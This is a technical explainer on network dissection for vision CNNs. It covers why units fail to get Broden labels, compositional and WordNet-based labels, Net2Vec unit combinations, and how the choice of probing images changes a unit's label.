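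Earlier layers have finer maps and smaller blobs. That helps with the blob, but the 0.5% requirement stays the same.

#### Units that are active mostly in one category's images

A unit is active on 0.5% of pixels across the whole dataset, but its score for a concept uses only the images with labels in that concept's category. Every image has color labels, so the share is still 0.5% for colors. For other categories, it can be higher or lower.

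Textures show the largest shift. They come from 5,640 images, about 9% of Broden. If all of a unit's strong activity falls in these images, it is active on about 5.6% of their pixels and can score above 0.04 for any texture that covers more than 0.22% of them. If only 1% of its activity falls there, it is active on 0.056% of the pixels and cannot score above 0.04 for a texture that covers more than 1.4%. The average texture covers 2.5%, so the first unit can score above 0.04 for it, but the second cannot, even if all its active pixels in those images are on that texture.

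The range shifts less for objects, since around half of Broden's images have object labels. A unit that is active only in these images covers about 1% of their pixels and can pass the threshold for objects that cover between 0.04% and 25%. The pixel counts in the results file already follow the category rule, so they are a better basis than an assumed 0.5% for deciding whether a concept was too large or too small.

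### Reasons for a score below the cutoff

A score below 0.04 can have any of the following causes, and more than one may apply to the same unit:

1. The vocabulary has no word for what the unit responds to. Search the label list for the word and its synonyms, since the merge may have renamed it.
2. The vocabulary has a related word at the wrong granularity, as with "windowpane" for shop windows. The best concept in each category often gives a hint, even when its score is low.
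3. The images are unsuitable or the annotation is faulty. The probing dataset may contain few examples of the thing, or the unit may be active on examples that nobody outlined.
4. The concept is too large or too small. Divide the smaller of the two pixel counts, the concept's and the unit's, by the larger. If the result is 0.04 or less, the unit could not have received that label.
5. Several units represent the concept together. A combination of them may match it much better than any single one.
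6. The unit's activity has no pattern that a person could name. Consider this only after the other checks have failed to explain the score.

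## Checking whether the vocabulary contains the unit's concept

A missing word is the cheapest of these causes to check, because the check takes only some pictures and a text search. The order of the steps matters:

1. Display the images that activate the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and keep the label out of sight.
2. Write a short phrase for what the regions have in common, and count how many of the images fit it.
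3. Search Broden's label list for the phrase, then for synonyms and for broader and narrower words.
4. Only then look at the unit's label, its score and the best match in each category.

Someone who has already read the label "chequered" will notice the grid in a picture of an office block, where another person may just see windows. For a similar reason, Zhou and colleagues in 2014 chose workers who knew nothing about the network, expecting their tags to be less biased. It also helps to have a second person write a phrase independently and to search the vocabulary for both phrases.

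The images that activate a unit most strongly show only a small part of what the score measures. For a conv5 unit in AlexNet, fifteen images contain at most 2,535 activation values, less than 5% of the roughly 53,000 that count as strong across Broden. The set should therefore also include a few images where the unit's activation is just above its threshold. If the phrase fits the top images but not these, it describes only part of the unit's strong activity.

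Searching the list is necessary because guessing what it contains is unreliable. Broden has entries as specific as "shop window" and "wrestling ring", both of which appear in MIT CSAIL's published results for an AlexNet, but it has none for the corner of a room. The concept is missing only if no entry comes close to it. A match or near match points to another cause, such as granularity or mask size.

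### People's descriptions and Broden's labels

Bau and colleagues ran a large version of this comparison in 2017, on all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs in 205 scene categories. According to the longer paper by Zhou and colleagues, three people independently wrote a short phrase describing each unit, based on its top image patches, and rated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three differed. Raters on Mechanical Turk then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units with a valid phrase entered the comparison.

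For each of these units, raters saw one phrase and 15 images with the most active patches highlighted. They judged, yes or no, whether the phrase described most of the patches. The researchers mixed the human phrases and the Broden labels in random order and did not tell the raters which was which.

| Layer | Units with an agreed human description | Human descriptions accepted | Broden labels accepted |
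|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Across the five layers, raters accepted the human phrase for about 83% of the 882 units and the Broden label for about 58%. The comparison favored the human phrases because it included only units whose phrase raters had already accepted once. That advantage is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 percentage points in conv1.

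Bau and colleagues attributed the low conv1 figure to a shortage of suitable color and texture words, and the breakdown in the longer paper fits that explanation. Of the 57 conv1 units, 36 fall under color and 19 under texture, and Broden has only 58 words for the two categories combined. Raters accepted Broden's labels for 44% of the color units and 26% of the texture units.

Two causes besides the vocabulary probably contribute to the gap. People also found textures hard to describe, and raters accepted only 68% of the human phrases for the texture units in conv1. The scoring rule also limits the IoU for common colors, so a unit for such a color can get a worse label even when the right word is on the list. Rerunning the evaluation with more words would have shown how much of the gap comes from the vocabulary, but Bau and colleagues did not do this.

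Broden's labels are still weak for textures in conv5, the last layer. For the 23 texture units, raters accepted 39% of the Broden labels and 96% of the human phrases. For the 114 object units, they accepted 75% of the Broden labels and 90% of the human phrases. Broden did slightly better than people on the 21 scene units, with 86% against 81%, but that is a difference of only one unit. A texture label on a conv5 unit is therefore worth checking, since it is less likely than an object or scene label to fit the unit's top images.

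### The published count for conv3

MIT CSAIL's results page for the conv3 layer of an AlexNet lists 101 of 384 units as passing the 0.04 cutoff, with 38 different concepts. In a different trained network, people agreed on a description for 247 of 384 conv3 units. Because the networks differ, the difference of 146 is not a count of units that had a meaning but no label.

The unit numbers show that the conv3 page belongs to a series of snapshots from a different training run than the AlexNet in the earlier human study. On their project page, Bau and colleagues list four conv5 units of that AlexNet: 13 for lamps, 53 for stairways, 138 for heads and 215 for castles. MIT CSAIL's conv5 page for the series lists the best matches for the same four numbers as "building", "bicycle", "mountain" and "work surface". Shifting the numbering by one would not make the lists agree, since the neighbors of unit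 13 are "sidewalk" and "house". The series does match the training run in the longer paper, where Zhou and colleagues describe unit 74 as a car detector and unit 108 as an airplane detector.

A rough comparison is still possible because the architecture and type of training images are the same. Bau and colleagues retrained this kind of AlexNet from different random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time. MIT CSAIL's results page for another AlexNet lists 110 conv3 units above the cutoff. If the network that people described also had about 100, at least 140 or so of its conv3 units would have had an agreed description but no label.

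Broden had a word for many of those units. Raters accepted the Broden label for 54% of the 247 units, or about 133. Only about 100 units would have passed the cutoff, so some of the accepted labels must have scored below 0.04. The remaining 114 units, for which raters rejected Broden's best word, are better candidates for a missing word. Even this number is probably too high, because raters also rejected 17% of the human phrases.

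The 101 labels on the results page are also weaker evidence than they look. Of these, 57 are textures, and in the human evaluation raters accepted only 42% of the Broden labels for conv3 texture units, the lowest share of any type in that layer. Another 23 units on the page have scores that round to 0.04 but are just below the cutoff, so a reader using the rounded scores would count 124 detectors.

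### No label, or the nearest wrong one

If the vocabulary lacks a unit's concept, the unit may get no label, in which case the researcher at least knows to look further. Or it may get a wrong label, if another concept overlaps with the unit's activity enough to pass the cutoff. Nothing in the results file distinguishes such a label from a correct one.

A person described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but network dissection labeled it "crosswalk". Broden has the textures "lined", "striped" and "banded", but these cover lines in every direction. A unit that responds only to horizontal lines misses the others, which lowers its score for all three textures. In street photographs, crosswalk bars often run roughly across the image, which is probably why "crosswalk" scored higher.

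The unit that a person called "windows" and network dissection called "chequered" is less clear. The vocabulary has a word for the human description, since "windowpane" is the best match for two units on the MIT CSAIL page for conv3. The unit may respond to regular rows of windows, as on an office block, in which case "windowpane" is too broad and "chequered" leaves out the windows. Testing the unit on images that fit only one description would help decide between them. If the unit is active on a chessboard but not on a single large window, "chequered" is the better label, and the reverse result would favor "windows". If it is active only when a grid and windows appear together, the vocabulary has no single word for it.

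The label "chequered" is especially suspect because barely trained units receive it too. MIT CSAIL lists the conv3 units of an AlexNet after nine training iterations, when the network had seen only about 2,300 images. Of the 384 units, 55 already passed the cutoff, but they matched only 10 different concepts. At least ten of the units were labeled "chequered", with IoUs of 0.06 to 0.08. A unit can evidently match this texture without having learned much about scenes.

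A high score does not rule out a wrong label either, so checking only the unlabeled units can miss mislabeled ones. On the project page, Bau and colleagues show unit 759 of a GoogLeNet layer as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the cutoff. In their paper, they describe the same unit as active on white ellipsoids as well as jets. Broden has no label for ellipsoids, so "airplane" was the closest match.

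### Kinds of concept that Broden lacks

Broden's six categories come from what its source datasets annotate. A concept outside those categories has no label, however common it is in photographs, and some other concepts have only a broad label.

| Kind of concept | Closest words in Broden | A unit that responds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of lines and edges | "lined", "striped", "banded" | the conv4 unit for horizontal lines, labeled "crosswalk" |
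| Shape | objects that have the shape | GoogLeNet's unit 759 for white ellipsoids, labeled "airplane" |
| Actions | "person", "head", "arm" | some of the nine units for people in the 2014 study |
| Varieties within a species | "dog", "cat", "horse" | unit 15 in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for white dogs |

Shape may be the most serious of these gaps. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on scenes, and compared the concepts of its 256 conv5 units before and after. The concept changed for 117 units. The researchers sorted these by what the old and new concepts had in common:

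- 47 kept a similar shape
- 31 kept a similar texture
- 18 kept similar colors
- 13 kept a similar type of object
- 8 had no clear similarity

Shape was the most common link between the old concept and the new one, and it is the only one of the four that Broden has no words for. A unit that responds to the same shape throughout could therefore appear to switch from one object to another. The sorting doesn't prove that this happened, since a unit's response can change while the shape stays similar, but it is a reason to check the outline of the active regions before accepting an object name.

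Curves have the same problem as straight lines. "Swirly" and "spiralled" are texture labels for whole images, and neither distinguishes a curve that opens to the left from one that opens to the right. A unit in an early layer may respond to only one of the two.

Actions are hard to capture because Broden annotates what is in a photograph and where, but not what is happening. A unit that detects sitting people could at best be labeled "person", or a part such as "leg", and its IoU would fall for every standing person it didn't respond to. For varieties within a species, the difficulty depends on the network. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, so training on them rewards a network for telling breeds apart, but Broden has only the label "dog".

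Broden has no category for written text or lighting. A unit for text would have to match objects that carry text, such as "book". A unit for shadows would probably match a dark color best, and a unit for the boundary between light and shade would match nothing well. These examples are inferred from Broden's categories rather than taken from observed units.

### What a longer list would add

ADE20K can help test whether more annotation would close the gap. Zhou and colleagues tracked how often its annotator had to add a new class. New classes became rarer as the annotator outlined more objects, but they never stopped appearing. By the time the dataset had 434,826 outlined objects in 2,693 classes, the annotator was adding one class for about every 300 objects.

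At 19.5 objects per image, the annotator adds one new word for every 15 photographs. If each outline takes 79 seconds, as estimated for PASCAL VOC, each new word takes more than six hours of work. To lengthen the object list by a tenth, the annotator would have to outline at least 81,000 more objects, almost a fifth of the existing total, and more if new words keep getting rarer.

A new word also starts with a single example, while Broden requires at least ten images. Only 270 of ADE20K's object classes have more than 100 outlined instances. *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context* (2020), which uses ADE20K to learn which objects appear together, starts from the same July 2016 release as Broden, with 3,148 object labels. It keeps only objects and scenes that occur in at least five images, and only images with at least two different objects, which leaves 1,140 object labels. The rarest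 of these, "carriage", appears in five images, while "wall" appears in 11,559. Broden could gain some words by lowering its minimum from ten images to five, but the score for each of those words would depend on fewer than ten images.

Many object classes also cover too few pixels to serve as labels. Zhou and colleagues report that the 150 largest classes by total area cover 92.75% of ADE20K's pixels, which leaves at most 7.25% for the other 2,543. At most 362 of these could each exceed 0.02%, the minimum a concept needs to label a unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels. So even if Broden included all 2,693 of ADE20K's object classes, more than 2,100 would be too small to label such a unit. Making them usable would require new images in which the objects are large or frequent.

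The annotator was also not always consistent in naming objects. Six months after the first round, the annotator outlined 61 of the images again and used a different name for 6.0% of the pixels, for example "truck" instead of "car". Zhou and colleagues expect precise definitions to reduce these errors, but note that such definitions are much harder to write for a large and growing vocabulary.

More annotation of this kind would therefore help label a unit whose concept is a fairly common object that Broden lacks. It would do little for a unit that responds to horizontal lines or ellipsoids, because outlining objects and parts only adds labels for objects and parts. Labeling those units requires a new category of label. Segmentation models and free text can supply some missing words without more manual outlining.

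### Units that people could not describe either

Some unlabeled units may have no coherent pattern to name, in which case no vocabulary would help. The 2017 evaluation offers some evidence for this. It excluded 494 of AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional units (36%) from the comparison because they had no valid human description. People wrote the descriptions without a fixed list to choose from, so gaps in Broden cannot be the reason. The 2014 study is also consistent with this, since about 40% of the units in each layer fell below 75% precision.

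These figures count the units for which people failed to find a good phrase, but one may still exist, since the researchers submitted only one phrase per unit for validation. Conv1 filters respond to the simplest patterns in the network, such as edges and patches of color, yet 39 of the layer's 96 units had no valid description, compared with 62 of 256 in conv5. An edge at a particular angle between two particular colors is a regular pattern, but few people would think to describe it that way after looking at small patches of photographs.

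The results of an experiment that mixed units are harder to explain by concepts missing from Broden. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to AlexNet's conv5 layer, which replaces each of the 256 units with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original values. The number of unique detectors still fell by 80%, although Broden hadn't changed. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers, and the network recognized scenes with 51.7% accuracy using a rotated version and 51.9% using the original.

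The vocabulary was the same before and after the rotation, so the mixing must have caused the loss of labels. A layer can evidently be just as useful when few of its units match a word. Some units in ordinary networks may plausibly be mixtures too, although the experiment does not show how many.

A unit's top images give some indication of whether it has a pattern. If they fall into a few clear groups, such as horses and dogs, the unit has a pattern that one word doesn't capture, and a label that combines several concepts may fit. If several people sort the images and find no groups, it becomes more likely that the unit has no pattern. The unit's record should then include how many people tried and how many images they saw, so that a later reader can judge how thorough the search was.

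## Choosing how fine the labels are and combining them

Broden's label "dog" is too broad for a unit that responds to one breed and too narrow for a unit that responds to both dogs and horses. Researchers can fix some of these mismatches without new annotations, either by taking broader words from a dictionary or by combining existing labels into formulas.

### Units finer than a label

Whether a unit that detects a single dog breed gets the label "dog" depends on how many other dogs the dataset contains. If the unit's mask matches the breed exactly, its IoU with "dog" equals the breed's share of all dog pixels. A breed that makes up a tenth of those pixels gives an IoU of 0.10, and the unit gets the label "dog", which is correct but vague. If the images contain thirty equally common breeds, the IoU is 0.033, which is too low for a label.

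PASCAL VOC annotates all dogs as a single class, so a unit that responds to only one kind of dog cannot get a more specific label from it. A unit that responds to only one kind of leg lacks a precise label because Broden's merge pooled the legs of cats with those of people. Some of this detail can be recovered, since pixels labeled both "cat" and "leg" are cats' legs. Distinctions such as "left" and "front" survive only in the original Pascal-Part files.

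### Units broader than any label

Bau and colleagues describe unit 225 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e as active on horses and dogs. Network dissection gives each unit one name, so the name for a unit like this covers at best half of what it responds to. This limit comes from the original annotations, not from merging them. An annotator who outlines a horse labels it "horse" and does not also mark it as an animal, so no mask covers both species.

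With more species, a unit can end up with no label at all. Suppose its 5,000 active pixels fall evenly on ten species, each of which covers 10,000 pixels. The unit shares 500 pixels with each species, so its IoU with each is 500/14,500 = 0.034, which is too low for a label even though all its activity is on animals.

Both errors can affect the same unit. *Net2Vec* shows filter 66 in AlexNet's conv5, which appears selective for the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. That is broader than any one species but narrower than Broden's "torso" label, which probably also includes people's torsos because Broden merges labels by name.

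### Coarser words from WordNet

WordNet, a lexical database of English, links nouns by "is a" relations, so "cat" falls under "feline", which falls under "carnivore", which falls under "animal". Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used these links to give units names that Broden lacks. Every pixel that shows a cat also shows an animal, so the "animal" mask for an image is the union of the masks of all annotated concepts below "animal". This requires no new drawing, but each Broden label must be matched to the right WordNet entry. After this matching, 672 object labels yielded 1,177 concepts.

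Massidda and Bacciu tested the larger vocabulary on three networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. In AlexNet, the added concepts made up more than half of the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit, even at low IoU cutoffs. That share overstates the gain, because the count includes every concept above the cutoff, not just each unit's best match. In the paper's example hierarchy, "dog" is the only annotated concept below "canine", so the two concepts have identical masks and "canine" exceeds the cutoff whenever "dog" does.

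Some units keep their finer label when coarser words are added to the vocabulary. Unit 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18 keeps "house", with an IoU of 0.098, because "building" has an IoU of only 0.031. Every house is a building, but all the other buildings enlarge the union, which lowers the IoU.

The same paper proposes a second score, the share of a concept's pixels on which the unit is active. For unit 196, this score is highest for "bandstand" (0.631), "pavilion" (0.568) and "shed" (0.469). Because the score doesn't count activity outside the concept, it can reveal several partial meanings of one unit that would all score too low on IoU, but it is also a poor basis for giving the unit a single name.

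WordNet cannot supply finer labels. It has entries for many dog breeds, but splitting the "dog" mask by breed requires knowing which breed each photograph shows, which WordNet does not record. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* that an ontology can only be used to turn finer labels into coarser ones. They also found gaps in WordNet, which could not unify "cushion" and "pillow". When they compared formulas based on human masks with formulas based on a segmentation model's masks, differences in granularity affected 12% of the concepts, and WordNet could reconcile only a third of those.

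Another limit is that WordNet groups things by meaning rather than appearance. Any group that contains both horses and dogs also contains other mammals, and no group contains both jets and white ellipsoids.

### Combining words into a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let a label consist of several concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Each formula has a mask, just as a single concept does, so the IoU calculation stays the same. "Horse OR dog" marks every pixel with either label, "cat AND leg" marks the pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" marks the water pixels not labeled blue.

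The number of formulas is the difficulty. With Broden's 1,198 concepts and the three connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas:

1. Score every single concept against the unit, as in network dissection, and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using OR, AND and AND NOT.
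3. Work out the mask of each new formula and its IoU with the unit's mask.
4. Keep the ten best formulas and extend them again, until they reach the maximum length.
5. Label the unit with the formula that has the highest IoU.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A unit has 5,000 active pixels, mostly on horses and dogs, though it responds little to black ones.

| Label | Pixels it marks | Shared with the unit | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
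|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 0.22 |
| horse | 4,000 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 0.25 |
| animal (from WordNet) | 30,000 | 3,900 | 31,100 | 0.13 |
| horse OR dog | 10,000 | 3,800 | 11,200 | 0.34 |
| (horse OR dog) AND NOT black | 7,800 | 3,600 | 9,200 | 0.39 |

Network dissection would label this unit "horse" and leave out the dogs. "Animal" covers both species, but it also covers cats and cows, which don't activate the unit, so it scores lower than either word alone. The last formula loses 200 pixels shared with the unit but removes 2,000 where the unit is not active. "Horse AND dog" would score zero because no pixel shows both.

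Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, which has 512 units. They probed it with only the ADE20K part of Broden, which has labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colors. This leaves out the texture and material labels, but it avoids a problem with NOT. In the full Broden, "AND NOT striped" would be true of every pixel in an image whose source has no texture labels.

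The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts. It rose steadily with the permitted formula length, reaching 0.099 at ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas raised it little further. Network dissection had labeled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of length three reached 0.12, and the best of length ten reached 0.17. The length-ten formula combined eight kinds of pitch, court and stadium and excluded football fields and railings. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, but Broden has labels only for particular kinds.

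### What the higher IoU shows

Raising the limit on formula length adds formulas to the search without removing any, so the best IoU can only rise or stay the same.

How easily it rises is a matter of arithmetic. Let the current formula share I pixels with the unit, and let U be the number of pixels in either mask. Adding a new concept with OR brings in s more shared pixels and e pixels where the unit is inactive. The new IoU is

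(I + s) / (U + e)

and it exceeds the old value I/U exactly when s/e > I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, a new word helps if the unit is active on just 5.6% of the pixels it adds. The unit may be inactive on the other 94%.

An unrelated concept would share about 0.5% of its pixels with the unit, so 5.6% is still eleven times the level expected by chance. But the search tries about 1,100 words at every step, so some will exceed that level by accident. To measure how often this happens, researchers could run a control in which they assign a unit's activation maps to the wrong images, repeat the search, and see how far the IoU rises by chance alone.

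*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* states that the maximum IoU would be 1 if formula length were unlimited. This is an idealization, since no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels. Mu and Andreas also saw IoU flatten after ten concepts, which suggests that real formulas stay far below 1. Still, an IoU means little without the formula length, and units that pass 0.04 only with three words should be counted separately from those that pass with one.

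The number of different labels also rises with formula length. With single concepts, 42% of the labels in the ResNet-18 layer belonged to only one unit, and fifteen units shared "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique. Mu and Andreas read this as a sign of specialized units, but much of the increase probably comes from the larger number of available formulas. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as two labels, although both describe bathrooms.

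There is better evidence that the formulas capture something real. The network classified images more accurately when units with high-scoring formulas were active (r = 0.31), and this correlation grew with formula length. Mu and Andreas also used formulas to predict mistakes. A unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the scene "swimming hole". When they made the water in such a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto" in this network and several others. This approach would be unlikely to work if the formula only fitted accidents of the probing images.

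### One missing word or several meanings

Every word in a formula still comes from the annotations. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a feature absent from the dataset cannot appear in an explanation. The explanation can instead list things that have the missing feature.

They inspected a random sample of 128 units with formulas of up to ten concepts and sorted them by hand:

| What the formula describes | Units | Share of sample |
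|---|---|---|
| one visual theme, with words of related meaning | 50 | 39% |
| one visual theme, with words of unrelated meaning | 28 | 22% |
| a narrower version of a concept, using AND NOT | 10 | 8% |
| at least some unrelated things | 40 | 31% |

The 28 units whose formulas join unrelated words are the most likely to lack a single name. For one of them, the formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images show that all three have vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate. Someone who read only the formula would conclude that the unit detects several unrelated things.

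Sorting by hand also has the opposite weakness, because a person who looks for a common theme will often find one. Testing the unit on new images is more reliable. If the rails unit responds to a garden fence or the bars of a cage, "vertical rails" is the better description. If it responds to cradles and buses but not to fences, the formula is right.

The same doubt applies to units that seem to have several meanings. One unit that contributed to the scene "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's prediction to "clean room", though other networks did not make this mistake. But clean rooms, ice and igloos are all pale and smooth, so the unit may have a single meaning that the vocabulary has no word for.

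### Better searches and weaker activations

Beam search cannot return to a formula it has discarded, so it can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* introduces an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula among those of up to three concepts built one concept at a time. It calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a formula could reach, and discards the formula if that limit is below a score that another formula is guaranteed to reach. On Broden, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet.

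For the ResNet units with a different result, the mean IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077, but in about three-quarters of these cases the better formula contained different concepts. Formulas with nearly the same IoU can therefore differ in meaning, so a single word in a formula is less reliable than the formula's score would suggest.

A label with AND NOT can imply an exception that the dataset doesn't test. For example, one beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without the untested exception. Counting the images that contain both concepts before interpreting an exclusion would show whether the dataset can test it.

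On Broden, the search for a formula guaranteed to be optimal took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the plain beam search. Beam searches that first estimate which formulas are worth scoring took around two minutes and found the same formulas as the plain version. For a layer of 512 units processed one after another, the optimal search would take about a month and the faster beam searches less than a day, so the optimal search makes most sense for a few important units.

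These formulas describe only a unit's strongest activity. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* uses a clustering algorithm to divide all of a unit's nonzero activations into ranges and finds a formula for each range. This may help label units that have no label, because a unit that matches no concept at its highest activations may match one at lower activations.

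The lower ranges can score well even when their explanations are uninformative. La Rosa and Gilpin ran this method with five ranges on a ResNet-18 and ADE20K's human annotations. The mean IoU was 0.219 for the lowest range and 0.070 for the highest, but the lowest range often gets a default formula with words such as "building". Weak activity covers a large area, and large masks overlap by chance. Two unrelated masks that cover 30% and 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.21.

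The three-concept formula left most of the strongest activity unexplained. On average in the highest range, it covered only 18% of the unit's active pixels, and the unit was active on 14% of the formula's pixels.

The 2023 method also includes a test that does not depend on overlap. It hides everything in an image except the region the formula marks and compares the unit's activations before and after. If the activations stay similar, the marked region alone is enough to produce the response, and if they drop, the response also depended on something around that region.

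*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron* (2024) combines an ontology with formulas. It labels units by concept induction, which uses the ontology to find an expression that fits a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. One unit gets the label "footboard, chain", which means both concepts are present. The labels apply to whole images, so an image can satisfy this one even if no pixel shows both, whereas the same AND in a pixel-based search would require the two masks to overlap.

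### Concepts spread over several units

*Net2Vec* combines several units to match one concept, whereas formulas combine several concepts to describe one unit. For each concept with pixel masks, it learns a weight for every unit in a layer. At each position, it adds up the weights of the units active above their thresholds and marks the position if the sum is positive. A unit that tends to be active on dogs gets a positive weight for "dog", and one that is active on the grass around them can get a negative weight.

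A concept spread across many units can leave all of them unlabeled. Suppose "dog" covers 10,000 pixels, and sixteen units have 5,000 active pixels each. If each unit covers a different 500 of the dog pixels, together they cover 80% of them. But each unit has an IoU of only 500/14,500 = 0.034, so network dissection would report no dog detector, even though "dog" is in the vocabulary.

*Net2Vec* learned a weighted combination of units for each of 682 Broden concepts, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and compared it with the best single unit on images held back from training. The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of the concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. For some colors it scored up to four times as high. Most of the concepts for which the single unit did better either had fewer than 100 training images, so the weights overfit, or were objects that filled less than 1% of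 an image.

The number of units needed depends on the kind of concept. In conv5, the score peaked with the eight most heavily weighted units for parts and materials, sixteen for objects, and 128 (half the layer) for colors. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature* (2023) uses the sixteen-unit version as a baseline, along with single units and the full set.

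These scores are not on the same scale as network dissection's, because *Net2Vec* calculates IoU only over images that contain the concept. Activity in other images doesn't lower the score of a unit or a combination, so a combination that marks every four-legged animal would score well for "dog". Combinations and single units can still be compared fairly, since both are scored the same way, but network dissection's 0.04 cutoff does not apply to these scores.

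The weights can help with a unit that has no label, because its share of a concept's total absolute weight shows how much it contributes to that concept. In conv5, the positive weights correlated significantly with the units' own IoU scores for 82% of the concepts, so a low runner-up score in the network dissection results is a sensible place to start. If a unit and several of its neighbors each have an IoU of 0.02 for "dog", learning a combination for "dog" would show whether they encode it together.

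## Checking the images and their annotations

A unit's label depends on the images as well as the vocabulary. Using different images changes the unit's activation threshold, how often each concept occurs and what appears beside it, so the same unit can get a different label from the same vocabulary. Annotation errors can also affect the label, because network dissection treats every mask as correct.

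### How the images change a score

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares the ADE20K and Pascal photographs in Broden. A concept's base rate is the share of images it appears in. For dogs, the base rate is 12.0% in the Pascal images but only 0.5% in the ADE20K images.

The base rate affects the unit's mask through the threshold T_k, which is set so that every unit is active at 0.5% of the positions in whatever images the researcher uses. In the Pascal photographs, a dog unit can reach that share with about one position in 24 of each dog picture, so its mask can consist entirely of strong responses to dogs. In the ADE20K photographs, it could reach that share on dog pictures alone only if it were active at every position of every dog picture, including the floor and the walls. The threshold is therefore low enough that the mask also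 includes other things that activate the unit, perhaps shaggy rugs. If most of these other regions belong to one concept, the unit may be labeled with that concept instead.

A low base rate also limits the score directly. At the standard settings, a concept must cover more than 0.02% of the pixels to label a unit. Dogs in ADE20K reach this only if they cover, on average, more than 4% of each photograph they appear in, equivalent to a square about 45 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. In Pascal, 0.17% is enough. The same unit could be labeled "dog" with one dataset and remain unlabeled with the other, even though both include that label.

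An object's surroundings can affect a unit's label because the unit's mask is coarse. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has a 7 by 7 activation map for a 224-pixel image, so neighboring values are 32 pixels apart. A unit that responds to boats will also mark some of the water around them. If the photographs show small boats on a wide sea, "sea" may score higher than "boat", while close-ups of boats would favor "boat". Ramaswamy and colleagues list unit 341, which gets the label "sea" with the ADE20K photographs (IoU 0.153) and "boat" with the Pascal photographs (0.076). The coarse mask may explain the difference, but the unit might also respond to something that both kinds of picture share, such as a horizon over water.

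*CLIP dissect* isolates the influence of the images in an experiment that changes them while keeping the words the same. The experiment used the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 units stands for one class, so a unit's correct name is its class name. The method chose each unit's name from the list of 1,000 classes.

| Probing images | Units with the correct name |
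|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training images | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

The number of images can't explain this ranking, since the CIFAR-100 training set and the ImageNet validation set have 50,000 images each. CIFAR-100's pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which probably explains some of its poor result, but Broden's pictures are larger and using them still reduced the number of correct names by about a quarter. Adding Broden to the ImageNet pictures did not worsen the results, so Broden alone did worse because it lacked suitable images.

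CLIP-Dissect doesn't compare masks, so these percentages don't carry over to network dissection. A missing concept affects IoU-based methods more severely, since any concept without examples in the probing images scores zero for every unit. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* that adding slight random noise to the probing images can also change units' labels, even when the images' content stays the same.

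### One network labeled with two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested network dissection. They took a ResNet-18 trained on the scene photographs of Places365 and labeled its last convolutional layer twice with *NetDissect-Lite*, once using Broden's ADE20K subset (19,733 photographs) and once using its Pascal subset (10,103 photographs). Both subsets have labels for objects and their parts.

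Of the layer's 512 units, 123 passed the 0.04 cutoff with both sets. The paper's main text reports that 60 of these units got very different names, while the appendix gives 69. By either count, the labels disagreed for about half of the 123 units.

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
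| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv monitor | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |

The count depends on which names someone considers similar. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted "runway" and "airplane" as similar, although they are different things that appear together. In the appendix, they counted "car" and "bus" as very different. Another reader would get a somewhat different total, but no reasonable reader would treat "pool table" and "horse" as the same label.

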